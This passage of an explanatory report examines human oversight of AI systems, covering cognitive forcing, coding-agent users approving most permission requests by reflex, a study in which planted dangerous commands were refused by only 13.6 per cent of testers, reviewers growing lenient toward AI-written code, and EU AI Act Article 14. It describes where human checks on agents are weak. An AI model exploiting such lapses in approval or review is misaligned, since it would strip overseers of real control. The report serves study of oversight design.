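A designer can also change when the overseer sees the AI's advice. In experiments published in 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied "cognitive forcing", or making people think before they accept an AI's answer. One method is to ask for their own judgment first. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* says the experiments found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, and adds that this approach can improve the joint performance of people and AI.

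The drawback is that people may keep their first answer when the AI is right, as experiments by Dzindolet and by Schemmer and their colleagues suggested.

In an invented example, an overseer and an AI disagree on 40 cases. If she sees the AI's advice at once, she accepts 80 per cent of the right advice and 80 per cent of the wrong advice. If she has to answer before seeing it, she accepts 60 per cent of the right advice and 40 per cent of the wrong advice.

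| Disagreements in which the AI is right | Her correct decisions if she sees the advice at once | Her correct decisions if she answers first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 26 | 24 |
| 20 of 40 | 20 | 24 |

Answering first halves how often she accepts wrong advice in both rows, but it improves her decisions only in the second. Before adding this step, a designer should find out how often the AI is right when it disagrees with its users.

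An overseer of an AI agent can't work out in advance what each of several hundred commands should be, but she could agree on a plan with the agent before it starts. This might reduce overreliance in the same way, but that is an extrapolation from experiments on single decisions.

### Approval requests

Many AI agents ask their users for permission before acting. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. The company suggests that many users approve by reflex, but accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

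Careful reviewers can also have a high approval rate. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands, so an approval rate of 97 per cent might be too low. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposes, so they do not approve every request. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and they have fewer reasons to object to a command.

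Anthropic describes better evidence of carelessness in the same article. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked the same commands in 937 of the 1,053 cases (89 per cent). The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

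Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default in its own product. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no files of their own to lose. Some may have approved the command because they correctly assumed it could do no harm. People working on their own projects would probably catch more, although the experiment can't show how many more.

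The testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This could be a form of the cry-wolf effect, but tiredness and a wish to finish would produce the same decline. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the number of needless requests in sessions of the same length.

An alarm sounds because a detector has found some evidence of danger, but an agent may ask for approval just because an action belongs to a certain category. Such a request gives the user even less reason to look closely. Fewer and better-chosen requests would therefore probably help, but this is an extrapolation from alarm studies.

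Users' accounts suggest that fatigue is part of the problem. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when they were in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. Such reports can show how oversight fails, but they don't measure how often it does.

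Reviewers of AI-written code also seem to become more lenient. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between reviewers' earliest and latest work. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

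Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. The argument is weak, since reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, and better code gives them less to discuss. The researchers accept that the agents may have improved and that the study did not measure code quality directly.

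People can also oversee an agent without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the coding agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking every action to watching for signs of trouble, in which case a low number of approvals would be a poor measure of their attention.

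*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes testing overseers by planting known errors in an agent's output. This would directly measure how many errors they catch, which approval rates cannot do. It would also make errors more common, giving people more reason to look for them. The paper suggests rotating people between tasks and not letting anyone oversee work whose approval would benefit them. A company could try planted errors fairly easily, but it would need to make sure a missed one did no damage.

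### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it is not working properly, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

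The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of "automation bias", which it describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. This definition is broader than Mosier and Skitka's original one. Awareness of the tendency may not prevent it, and the experiments on disclosed limits and confidence displays give little reason to expect a general warning to help an overseer spot a particular error.

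These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These include systems for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so Article 14 will not cover most coding agents. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the date as 2 August 2028.

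The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to set out how companies can comply. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. A system could therefore meet a standard that required only a warning and a stop button, even if its overseers missed most of its mistakes. Requiring tests with known errors would reveal the problem.
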